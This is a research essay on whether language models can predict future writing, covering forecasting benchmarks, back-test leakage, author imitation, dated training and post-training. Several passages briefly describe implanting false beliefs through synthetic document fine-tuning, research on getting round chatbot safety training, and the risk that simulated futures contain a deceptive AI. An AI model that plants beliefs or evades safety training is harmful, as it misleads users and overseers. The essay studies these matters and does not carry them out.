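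Tournaments in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time avoid the frozen baseline. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals individually did better than every bot. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

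On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems forecast roughly as well as the best people. By August 2026, de Neufville thought language models were close to matching top forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. But none of these results measures how well a model trained in 2022 would have forecast 2027.

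### Testing on events that have already happened

Forecasts can take years to check, so researchers often use back-tests, in which they ask a model about past events as though it did not know the outcome. Several back-tests have found that models match superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat these results as conclusive, because information about the outcomes may have reached the models.

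A back-test can understate a model's error in real forecasting even if the model has never read the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) considers text written between the date of the supposed forecast and the end of the model's training. Events in that period affect both the text and the answer. For example, a model asked from the standpoint of January 2024 whether a shop chain will survive until 2026 may never have read about the chain's bankruptcy. But if its training data includes text from 2025, it may have read posts by the chain's former employees looking for work.

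The questions can also give away the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that someone is grading the question in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one back-test set they examined were trivial for this sort of reason. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports are often worse, because newspapers mostly report what happened. One was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

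A search engine restricted to old pages can still reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even if every page were dated correctly, the ranking could still reflect what happened later. Developers' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable, because a model may have seen some text from the following months.

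One might instead tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions whose answers depended indirectly on later events. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Asking it to think step by step reduced this to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up more facts from after the date. When it first had to state its cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it, the figure rose to 66.4%. Putting a date in a prompt evidently doesn't reliably make a model answer as of that date, even when the date is in a past that the model has read a great deal about.

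Vintage models largely avoid these leaks, and their results show why random guessing is the wrong standard for a forecast. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked such models about economic growth, giving them only the date in question. The outcomes could not have been in the models' training data, yet the best model reached an AUC of 0.64, meaning it ranked a period of strong growth above one of weak growth in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. General expectations about dates and eras therefore gave the models some ability to predict, and a modern model has to beat this score before its success counts as evidence of anything more, including memory. Arunkumar and colleagues found that most modern models did beat it, because they had memorised which years were good.

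Scores can mislead even without leaks, because many outcomes depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2024 answering questions about American politics in 2025. A careful forecaster averages over both possible results of the presidential election. A reckless one assumes a particular winner throughout and has about an even chance of an outstanding score. With enough entrants, a reckless forecaster will probably come first, which is one reason to be cautious about treating a single tournament win as evidence of skill.

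### From a forecast to a document

A model that was an excellent forecaster in 2022 might still have written a poor Christiano post for 2027. A forecasting question provides the subject and the possible outcomes, so the model only has to supply a number. The writer of a post also has to choose the subject, and by 2027 it may be one that nobody had named in 2022. A forecaster could correctly give a 50% probability to a new subject appearing without having any idea what it would be.

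The facts in a document also have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a tax rises only if one party wins an election, a subsidy ends only if the other party wins, and each party has an even chance. A forecaster would be right to give each change a 50% chance, but a writer who decides each one by a separate coin toss will describe an impossible situation half the time, with either both changes or neither. To avoid this, the writer needs to know how likely the second event is given the first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Forecasters whom the blog's author consulted in late 2026 thought the systems were still behind the best people at this, but expected gradual improvement.

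The systems that do well in forecasting tournaments also differ a lot from a base model that continues a page. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The request for a probability makes it clear that the user wants to know about the real future, whereas a heading dated 2027 could equally introduce text that only pretends to be from that year. The same network might therefore give a sensible forecast when asked for one and write an imitation of 2027 when given only the heading.

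Writing convincingly for a given date is difficult even when the date is in the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, found that recent reasoning models scored above 90% when they filled gaps in old texts or answered questions about the period. When they had to write passages to fit a given historical context, the best score was 71.7%. Talkie was only moderately good at matching the style of a particular decade, although its training data contained nothing written after 1930 apart from the leaks. Its writing tended to sound more modern than a typical nineteenth-century passage, probably because more of its books came from later decades. If a model drifts towards the best-represented years of its training data when writing for a date the data covers, it may well do the same for a date five years after the data ends.

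Researchers could directly measure the gap between what a model forecasts and what it writes. They could ask a base model trained on text up to 1930 how likely the United States was to have a Democratic president in 1935, then have it write a thousand newspaper articles under real mastheads from that year. If the model answered 60% but only 5% of the articles that named a president made him a Democrat, it would be failing to use its own forecast when it wrote. Researchers could also check whether the articles treated 1935 as the present, and whether they read more like real 1935 newspapers or like 1920s stories about the future. Facts about Roosevelt that had leaked into the training data would spoil this question, so researchers would need a question whose answer had not leaked.

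Levine and colleagues want to test whether vintage models can arrive at inventions from after their cutoff, such as the machines that Alan Turing described in 1936. This would show whether a model can supply a subject that nobody has named yet. Their early programming experiments show that the models are still far from this. Given a few examples in the prompt, vintage models could write new Python programs only if these were a single line long or needed a small change to an example. In talkie's most striking success, it received a function that shifted each letter five places forward in the alphabet and wrote the function that reversed the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus.

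## Whether models can predict what a named author will write next

Treutlein's example concerned one person, Christiano. His earlier posts give a model plenty of information about him, but he publishes few new ones to test its predictions against. "Predicting his next post" could mean matching his style, matching opinions he has already expressed, or anticipating an idea he has not yet published.

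Predicting an author's style, known opinions and new ideas are different abilities, and each needs different evidence. To test style, researchers can give a model the content of a real passage and compare the model's wording with the author's. To test known opinions, they can put the same new questions to the author and the model, and check whether the model predicts the author's answers better than a guess based on people like the author. To show that a model anticipated a new idea, they need text from after the model's training and some reason to think that a reader of the earlier work would not have expected the idea.

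### The Dennett experiment

An early, well-known experiment tested style and opinions together. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best. Judges tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

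*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did so 48% of the time. Ordinary participants, who were asked to pick out the human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time.

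Schwitzgebel and colleagues caution that the texts were short and that judges could not question the machine themselves, as they would in a Turing test. They also discuss superficial cues that could give an answer away, and answers that did not fit Dennett's views. The model dates from March 2022, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The experiment also does not show whether the model had the right distribution. Dennett answered each question once, so nobody could check whether the model's four answers varied in the way his might have. The researchers chose the questions, so the model never had to predict what he would want to write about.

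### Imitating how someone writes

Later work has tested style separately from content. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Both received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage. Readers then saw the real passage and judged which imitation was closer to the author's style.

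When the models had only these instructions, the 28 trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations. The reported odds ratio of 0.16 means they chose the AI passage about 29% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the test passages. The trained readers now chose the AI passage 74% of the time, and 516 general readers chose it 80% of the time. Authors with more published text were not noticeably easier to imitate.

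This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can capture a literary style, but the models were judged against other imitators, not against the authors themselves. They were also given the subject of each passage. A model that could write any of Christiano's arguments in his voice might still be unable to predict which argument he would make next.

Ordinary writers seem harder to imitate from a few samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 everyday authors. The models received five texts by each author and a summary of another, which they had to write in the author's style. A program trained to recognise whether two texts share an author then compared each imitation with the original. It attributed 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles to the original author, but only 17% to 21% of the imitated blog posts.

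For news, models that saw only the summary, with no samples of the journalist's writing, already scored 93% to 94%, so the samples can account for little of the figure. For blogs, the samples roughly doubled the rate, which was 8% to 10% without them. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their result doesn't conflict with the one for literary authors. It suggests that prompting a model with a few of Christiano's old posts would be a poor test of how well it could imitate him.

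### Predicting what someone thinks

The best evidence about opinions comes from people whom researchers have interviewed at length. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They varied the information they gave a language model about each person and had it predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped with the interview. The study was first posted in 2024 and has since been revised with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

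| Method of prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Model given demographic details | 60.4 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
| The same people's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Guessing the most common answer is an important baseline because it requires no knowledge of the individual. Given the interview and survey answers, the model closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Its accuracy depended very little on style. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, removing the participants' own way of speaking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

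Predictions were much worse when people had to make choices instead of reporting attitudes. In five economic games with real money, the model's average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it had the interview and survey answers, and 0.27 when it had only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people's survey answers also varied too little, with a spread 87% as large as the real one. So a model can predict individuals fairly well and still get the distribution of people's answers wrong.

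Other studies of "digital twins", models built to answer as a particular person would, disagree about how much personal information helps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 74.8% when models were given a detailed personal history and 74.6% when they were given only demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored as high as 62.9% because the measure gives partial credit for near misses.

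I suspect the results differ mainly because the studies required different kinds of extrapolation. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. The other study tested predictions further from the information the model had, much as the economic games did. If that is right, a model that has read all of Christiano's posts should predict him well on questions close to subjects he has written about, and much less well on a subject he has never discussed. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and measures.

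*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a data set of 2,058 people on which digital twins reached an accuracy of about 72%. Dividing by the people's own consistency raises this figure to 88%, though the predictions are the same. Accuracy also depends on how researchers present a person's history to the model. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model given 500 earlier answers in full predicted 57.3% of new answers exactly. This rose to 62.3% when it received a learned summary of which answers were relevant.

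All of these studies test simulations on questionnaires and set tasks. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that even the large interview study did not test whether a simulation could convince people who knew the person well, or whether it stayed accurate over time. Two weeks is very short compared with the five years in Treutlein's example. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) adds that a simulated person can sound plausible and still get the real person's answers wrong. This is also the main danger in judging an imitation post by reading it.

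### Anticipating new ideas

Researchers can test models on predicting research results instead of new ideas, because they can check the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two research ideas to a model, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would perform better in experiments. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the model's training data ended in June 2024. GPT-4.1 by itself was right about half the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier comparisons, and with a search tool restricted to papers from before June 2024, it was right 77% of the time.

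The researchers also compared the system with 25 specialists in language processing on 45 harder pairs. The system got 29 right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five specialists on each pair got 22 (48.9%). When the researchers counted only the specialist who had done best on each topic, the human score rose to 27, so the comparison is too small to show that the system beats the best people. On a set of unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, the system scored 63.6%.

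Fine-tuning helped an older model, GPT-3.5, much less, raising its accuracy from 45% to 53.7%. Its training data ended in September 2021, almost three years before the test ideas began to appear. The researchers suspect that its weaker reasoning and outdated knowledge both limited the improvement. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, but if outdated knowledge was a large part of the reason, predicting a post five years ahead may also be hard.

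Models can also predict numerical results to some extent. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 estimated other models' benchmark scores from descriptions of the experiments. Its estimates were off by about 15 points on average and correlated with the real scores at about 0.68.

In both experiments, as in forecasting tournaments, someone else had already supplied the subject. It is also hard to judge whether a model's idea is new. In an example from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), GPT-6-Sol answered that researchers had already "substantially" studied a question about predicting people's privacy choices. When asked separately to judge the same evidence, it gave only a 30% probability that they had. A researcher who used such a model to check whether a predicted idea was new could easily reject a successful prediction as old work.

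### What one post can show

One post cannot show that a model's probability distribution over an author's next post was correct. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.50 that Christiano's next post will be about forecasts, and another gives 0.63. If the post is about forecasts, the second model did slightly better, but this would happen half the time even if the first model were exactly right.

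Scoring many posts together gives more information. For models A and B, the evidence in n posts is

Σ_i log₂ [P_A(post i) / P_B(post i)]

where each bit doubles the odds in favour of A. If 0.50 is the true frequency, a post about forecasts gives 0.33 bits against the correct model and any other post gives 0.43 bits for it, so the average gain is about 0.05 bits per post. The table treats the posts' subjects as independent.

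| Number of posts | Expected evidence for the correct model (bits) | Chance that the posts favour the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 300 | 15.1 | 1% |

Few bloggers write 300 posts in five years, but larger disagreements between models can be settled with far fewer. If the true probability that a post covers an unfamiliar subject is 0.5 and a model gives it 0.05, the expected evidence against that model is about 1.2 bits per post, and ten posts would usually be enough. Such a comparison shows only which model is better, and both could still be far from the right distribution.

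A full text contains more evidence than its subject alone, but most of that evidence concerns style. Suppose a post has 1,500 tokens and modelling Christiano's style saves 0.1 bits on each, or 150 bits in total. Raising the probability of the correct subject from 1% to 25% would save fewer than 5 bits. On total score, a model that imitated his style well but had no information about his plans would easily beat one that predicted the subject but wrote in a generic voice.

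### A fair test

A better test would separate these contributions. The logarithm of a post's probability splits into three terms:

log P(post) = log P(subject) + log P(claims | subject) + log P(wording | subject, claims)

The baseline should reflect the author's style and nothing else about the author. It could take its subjects and claims from what other people in the field were writing, and its wording from a model fine-tuned on the author's earlier posts. If the model under test uses the same wording model, the part of the score due to wording cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference then measures the advantage of having information about what this particular author is likely to discuss and argue.

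That advantage could still come entirely from knowing the author's existing opinions. A second baseline should therefore predict that the author will repeat old subjects and positions as often as before, with a small probability left for new ones. A model would show some sign of anticipating new ideas only if it beat this baseline on the posts that contain them.

Nobody can compute the first two terms exactly, because the same claim can be worded in endless ways. Researchers could estimate them by having the model write a thousand posts from the same heading, then asking people who don't know where the posts came from to label their subjects and claims. If 300 of the thousand argue that progress will speed up, the model gives that claim a probability of about 0.3. Researchers have to list the claims before the real posts appear, because a list made afterwards would favour whatever the author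 turned out to say.

Researchers could then check calibration by counting how many of the claims appeared in the real posts. With 100 independent claims that each received a probability near 0.3, chance alone would shift the observed rate by about 5 percentage points either way. One author would rarely provide enough claims, so researchers would have to pool claims from many authors, and good calibration across 200 bloggers would not guarantee good calibration for Christiano. Park and colleagues ran a related test with 200 of their participants. They had the simulations give a probability for each possible survey answer, and scored these against a baseline that used only the distribution of answers in the sample.

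The test would have to use real posts published after the training cutoff, with a margin to guard against the kinds of leakage that make back-tests unreliable. It should also exclude posts whose argument the author had already given in a talk or a comment. Posts drafted with an AI system's help are a newer problem, because their wording may be easy for a model to predict for reasons unrelated to the author.

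None of the studies described here scored an author's unseen posts in this way, but researchers could begin without waiting five years. They could take an open base model trained on text up to 2022 and score it on posts from each year from 2023 to 2026. If its advantage over the style baseline shrank each year and reached zero by 2025, that would show roughly how long its knowledge of these authors stayed useful.

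## Whether different training could supply the missing prior

In 2022 Treutlein suspected that a model might never learn the right prior from its corpus alone. Ordinary training gives it little opportunity to do so, because developers shuffle the documents, so a text from 2021 may come before one from 2009, and many texts have no reliable date. The model therefore never has to predict a later year using only earlier ones. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, reviews the consequences. Language models get worse at predicting text from after their training period, making them larger does not solve the problem by itself, and further training on newer text recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

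Developers could change the order, labels or contents of the training text. They could also leave the training alone and restrict the prompts.

### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on its corpus in the order people wrote it. At every point in training, the model would have seen only the past and would have to predict what came next. A question about next week would then have the same form as its training tasks. Adam Jermyn, one of the group, had already made a similar suggestion in the comments on Treutlein's post, *Training goals for large language models*. He imagined training a model to predict tomorrow's newspaper from today's, with a time stamp on each, and thought the time stamps were important for getting the model to simulate a real history.

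Hubinger and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. If text arrives continuously, nearly all the intervals the model learns from are very short, but if developers leave long gaps, the model gets very few examples. If they have text from every year between 2013 and 2024 and want predictions five years ahead, only seven pairs of years are five years apart, and at most two of those five-year periods don't overlap.

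A model could instead reach 2027 by predicting one day at a time. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could probably extend a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead to much longer periods, but accuracy over short intervals doesn't guarantee accuracy over long ones. Suppose one researcher in five changes subject every year. If everyone has a 20% chance of changing each year, 33% will have kept their original subject after five years. If the same fifth changes every year and nobody else does, 80% will have kept it. The yearly rate is the same in both cases, so a model that has learned only that rate could get the five-year figure wrong.

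Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, tested how training on data in chronological order affects a model. They generated records of at least 25,000 invented people whose employers, cities and fields of study changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained some models on each person's records in order and others on the same records shuffled. When every record began with its year, the shuffled models gave good answers about any year in the period. The ordered models learned the most recent facts, quickly forgot earlier ones, and made little use of the year in a question.

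Zhao and Zhu explain this with mutual information, which here means the number of bits that the year provides about a fact once the person is known. Suppose someone worked for a bank until 2012 and then for a university, with equally many records from each job. In a stretch of training that mixes these records, the year provides 1 bit, because the two employers are equally likely without the year and the right one is certain with it. In a stretch where all the records come from 2005, the employer is always the bank, so the year provides 0 bits. Nearly all of an ordered model's training consists of stretches like this.

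The result supports the objection about short intervals. When neighbouring texts have nearly the same date, a model can do very well by assuming that nothing has changed, so training does little to teach it how things change over time. The experiment was limited because the largest network had only 682 million parameters and the invented careers presumably contained few trends that would help to predict someone's next job. Training in time order also helped models learn a new fact in 27% to 58% fewer steps.

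*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to real text, starting with models trained on text up to December 1999 and continuing to train them on later text. Their loss on held-out text kept falling, with a large drop in 2013. The researchers added high-quality web pages that year, so the drop is not evidence that the models had become better at anticipating the following year.

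### Dates and sources as labels

Hubinger and colleagues' other suggestion is to label every training text with its true date and web address. A researcher could then prompt the model with a label for an Alignment Forum post from 2027. The developers control these labels, whereas anyone can put a false date in a heading.

In the earlier example, every million documents contained ten pretences dated 2027 and g genuine pages with that date. When g was 0.1, a page dated 2027 had only a 0.01 probability of being genuine. Suppose developers label texts with their true dates, but mistakenly give one pretence in a thousand its fictional date. There are then 0.01 pretences labelled 2027 per million documents instead of ten, and the probability that a page with this label is genuine rises to 0.91.

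Labelling mistakes on ordinary pages could undo the improvement. If a typing error gives the label 2027 to one ordinary page in a million, the probability falls back to 0.09. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to making the labels as genuine as they can, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Researchers could still use false labels in prompts, because the model should ideally learn only how developers labelled the training data. They could also add other evidence to a prompt to make a labelling error a less likely explanation.

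If g is zero because the model has learned that data collection stopped in 2022, labels can't help. A corpus from 2022 would also contain no correct label for 2027. The model's inductive bias determines whether it treats a 2027 label as one more year in a series or as a sign of an error.

Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a refinement, which Hubinger and colleagues adopt. Developers would insert the labels at random points in each text, between an opening and a closing marker, probably with the date and address in random order. Someone could then stop a text anywhere, insert the opening marker, and read the probabilities the model gives to different dates and sources. This would be a useful way to check a post the model had written for 2027. If the model dated the post to 2022, it would have identified the post as an imitation.

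*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reports that Dhingra and co-authors tried date labels in 2022, by adding time stamps to a model's training. Labels for other attributes are already in use on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with a short description before each text, giving attributes such as its type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the description and the text. After that, the description stayed in the input, but the model was trained to predict only the text.

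Developers may find it hard to tell from the training loss whether labels have helped. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that the effect of labels on a model's abilities depended on the length of the prompt. Yet labels barely changed the loss, which well into a text was 0.7483 for a model trained without them and 0.7479 for one trained with the most detailed labels.

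### What dated models have shown

Accurate dates are also hard to obtain. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of training text. It sorted web pages by the date an archive copied them, but a page copied in 2015 may have existed since the 1990s. *TiMoE* (2025), which trains a separate network on each period and combines them according to the date, also uses copying dates. These dates are good enough for keeping later text out of a model, but if they were used as labels, the model would learn that people in 2015 wrote a good deal of text that really came from the 1990s.

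The cutoffs in DatedGPT seem to work. On news headlines about listed companies, the 2020 model's perplexity, which rises with its loss, increased from around 2020 onwards. Yan and colleagues also had each model classify headlines from the following year as good or bad for a company's shares. They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares returns with how much they vary, was 3.20. When the 2024 model classified all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training data, the ratio rose to 3.65.

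So a model can interpret news from a year its training data doesn't cover. That is much easier than predicting the news, because the headline already describes the event and the model only has to judge how the event will affect the next day's share price.

Yan and Tang came closer to testing prediction in a poster on DatedGPT, where they asked each model to complete sentences about 2020. The 2020 model gave "Joe Biden" a probability of 0.383 as the winner of the presidential election and "COVID" a probability of 0.264 as a top concern for the American economy. The earlier models are more informative about extrapolation. A good forecaster in 2019 would have given Biden a fair chance of winning but almost no chance to a word that did not yet exist. With many prompts about both familiar names and new ones, researchers could use the twelve models to measure how much forecasts worsen each year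 and how much of that is due to new names.

### Changing what a model takes to be true

Sometimes the difficulty is that a prompt describes something the model considers almost impossible, such as a complete solution to the alignment problem today. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could remove from the training data the information that makes it seem impossible. But the model might instead learn to predict which pages the filter leaves in. If developers delete every page that describes alignment as unsolved, the model might infer that researchers have solved it, or that somebody deletes such pages. In the second case, it would write pages that don't describe alignment as unsolved.

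Developers can also add text through synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat some claim as true, and developers train another model on them. Treutlein has worked on this method and posted *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* in April 2025.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply a model accepts such claims. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages per claim. They compared this method with instructing the model to believe the claim and with a technique that edits particular facts directly in the network.

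One of the claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Besides asking about baking temperatures, Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Instructions and synthetic documents affected these indirect answers, but direct editing mostly failed to.

The difference between instructions and documents appeared when Slocum and colleagues challenged what the models had been taught. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows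 an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still recognise it as false when asked to find the error in a text. For claims like this, the network's internal activity also differed from its activity for facts it had learned normally.

Some of the claims concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The unmodified model declined to answer half of the questions about such events because they were too recent. After training on the documents, it declined only 20% of them. This suggests that training on documents can extend the period a model will discuss as real. A worthwhile next experiment would test whether such training can also lead a model to predict that its data collection will continue, which would raise g directly.

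Documents cannot supply the content of 2027 in the same way, because somebody has to write them. If a language model invents 40,000 documents about research in 2027, training on them passes on that model's extrapolation, including its mistakes. A claim that someone published a full solution to alignment years ago would also conflict with a lot of other text, so it might be as fragile as the claim about gravity.

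### Labels as missing information

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* begins with the example of asking a chatbot for news articles from 2030. The chatbot might extrapolate from real news, borrow from science fiction, or write whatever sounds helpful, and the user can't tell which. The essay proposes training a model on explicit labels such as author, topic, type of text and date of publication. The model would learn both to infer labels from a text and to write a text from labels. A user could then ask for a text with the type "news article" and the date 2030.

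Most texts lack some of these labels, and a model can learn misleading patterns from which labels are present. If most of the texts with an author label are academic papers, adding an author's name to a prompt may make the result sound academic. The essay suggests estimating the missing labels while training the model, so that each improves the other. The same approach could apply to truth, which people have verified for relatively few claims. The Scientist AI programme's dataset, described earlier, similarly treats truth as a hidden variable.

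A model needs separate training to combine labels. Suppose half of Christiano's posts are about forecasts, and so are half of all posts from 2021. The share of his 2021 posts that are about forecasts could still be anything from none to all. The essay therefore recommends training on many different combinations of labels. But no combination that includes 2030 has any real examples.

The essay also wants a model's answers to be consistent in both directions. By Bayes' rule,

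P(text | date) × P(date) = P(date | text) × P(text)

If a model is asked for an article dated 2030 and writes one, then confidently dates it to 2021 when given only the text, at least one of its probabilities is wrong. Developers could penalise such mismatches during training. A commenter objects that some labels cannot be recovered, since nobody could work out an exact date from a day of the week and a phase of the moon. But to be consistent, the model only has to spread its probability over all the dates that fit.

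Consistency alone does not make the extrapolation correct. A model could write science fiction for 2030 and consistently date similar science fiction to 2030, with no real text from that year available to correct it. The essay acknowledges that the model might still draw on science fiction. It proposes research but reports no experiments, so the method's advantage over ordinary labels is untested.

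### Staying close to familiar text

Jermyn's first essay on the subject, *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), put no limit on how strange a prompt could be. It assumed the model would stay accurate under any condition, and proposed asking it for an alignment textbook from the year 4000, in a world that had banned research on machine learning capabilities in 2000. Jermyn recognised that the plan depended heavily on the assumption of accuracy.

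In a follow-up essay in July 2022, he considered which conditions could still be used if a model could not generalise that far. He worried that features of the training data might appear in the model's output even when a prompt ruled them out. A model asked for a history without an industrial revolution might still include aeroplanes because they were so common in its data. He therefore allowed only conditions on events after the training data ended, which would leave the recorded past unchanged.

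Researchers could still ask a model for the next five years of alignment research. They could specify that people had concentrated on a particular problem, or ask what those people later wished they had done differently. They could sample many such futures to explore a subject broadly. But Jermyn's restriction still permits a Christiano post from 2027, and it assumes that the model can predict real futures, which is in doubt.

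It also rules out long sequences of research. Jermyn thought that a future 50 years away had a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI system, whose writing the model might reproduce. Researchers could not safely avoid this problem by asking for five years of work, telling the model that the work existed today, and then asking for five more. If five years of research suddenly appeared, the most likely explanation would be a powerful AI system.

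Treutlein preferred much smaller steps. Researchers would have a model summarise a paper, criticise an argument or expand an outline, and then train it further on the research that resulted. Each prompt would resemble text the model had already seen, so the model's low average loss would be reasonable evidence that it would do well. But the model would not write a 2027 post until 2027, after training on text from 2026, and progress until then would depend on how much it helped the people using it.

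Small steps can also add up to a large error. Treutlein warned that a subtle bias might make the research drift slowly in less useful directions. Suppose 20% of posts are about subjects that the model writes about easily, and each round of writing and retraining raises the odds of those subjects by 5%. After one round, their share is 20.8%, and a researcher would need about 3,500 posts to get one bit of evidence of the change. After 40 rounds, their share is 64%, even though the researcher never used a prompt that was unfamiliar to the model at the time.

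Researchers could limit the drift by including new human writing in every round and comparing each version with the original model. They could also keep only the outputs they found useful, but the model would then learn from their choices as well as from what people write.

### What rewards do to the distribution

Post-training makes such choices deliberately. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that receive a high reward, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p is the base model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the model q with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from p is

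q(answer | prompt) ∝ p(answer | prompt) × exp(r(prompt, answer) / β)

Suppose the base model's distribution over the subject of Christiano's next post is correct, with probability 0.50 for forecasts, 0.37 for research methods and 0.13 for news. If raters give posts about research methods one extra point and β is 0.5, the odds of that subject rise by a factor of about 7.4. The probabilities become 0.15, 0.81 and 0.04. The new model may be more useful to a researcher who wants help with methods, but it predicts what Christiano will write less accurately.

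Hubinger and colleagues see this kind of training as another way to condition a model. On that interpretation, a post-trained model predicts text conditional on people rating it highly. That can be a sensible goal, but it differs from predicting the next post. A high rating for a 2027 post would mean only that today's raters found it plausible.

The penalty doesn't protect variety very well. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* points out that KL divergence depends on the direction of measurement, and that developers seem to use the direction that mainly penalises new behaviour. Suppose a base model divides its probability equally between two kinds of post, and the trained model stops writing one of them. The divergence is only 1 bit in the usual direction but infinite in the other.

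This account fits the 2025 and 2026 studies described at the beginning, which found that post-training can damage calibration. The essay's evidence on variety is anecdotal. Its author kept getting the same five story ideas from Claude, and noticed that AI systems use the name "Elara" unusually often. The simulated survey answers discussed earlier also varied less than people's real answers, but that study did not compare the model with its base version, so post-training may not be the cause.

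Post-training does not always make predictions worse. In the share-price test, instruction tuning raised the Sharpe ratio of Yan and colleagues' models from 0.78 to 3.20, while the ratio for PIT, another family of dated models, fell from 3.37 to 0.86. These figures partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to answer "good", "bad" or "neutral", so they are weak evidence about its underlying forecasts. They do show that the effect depends on how developers carry out the post-training.

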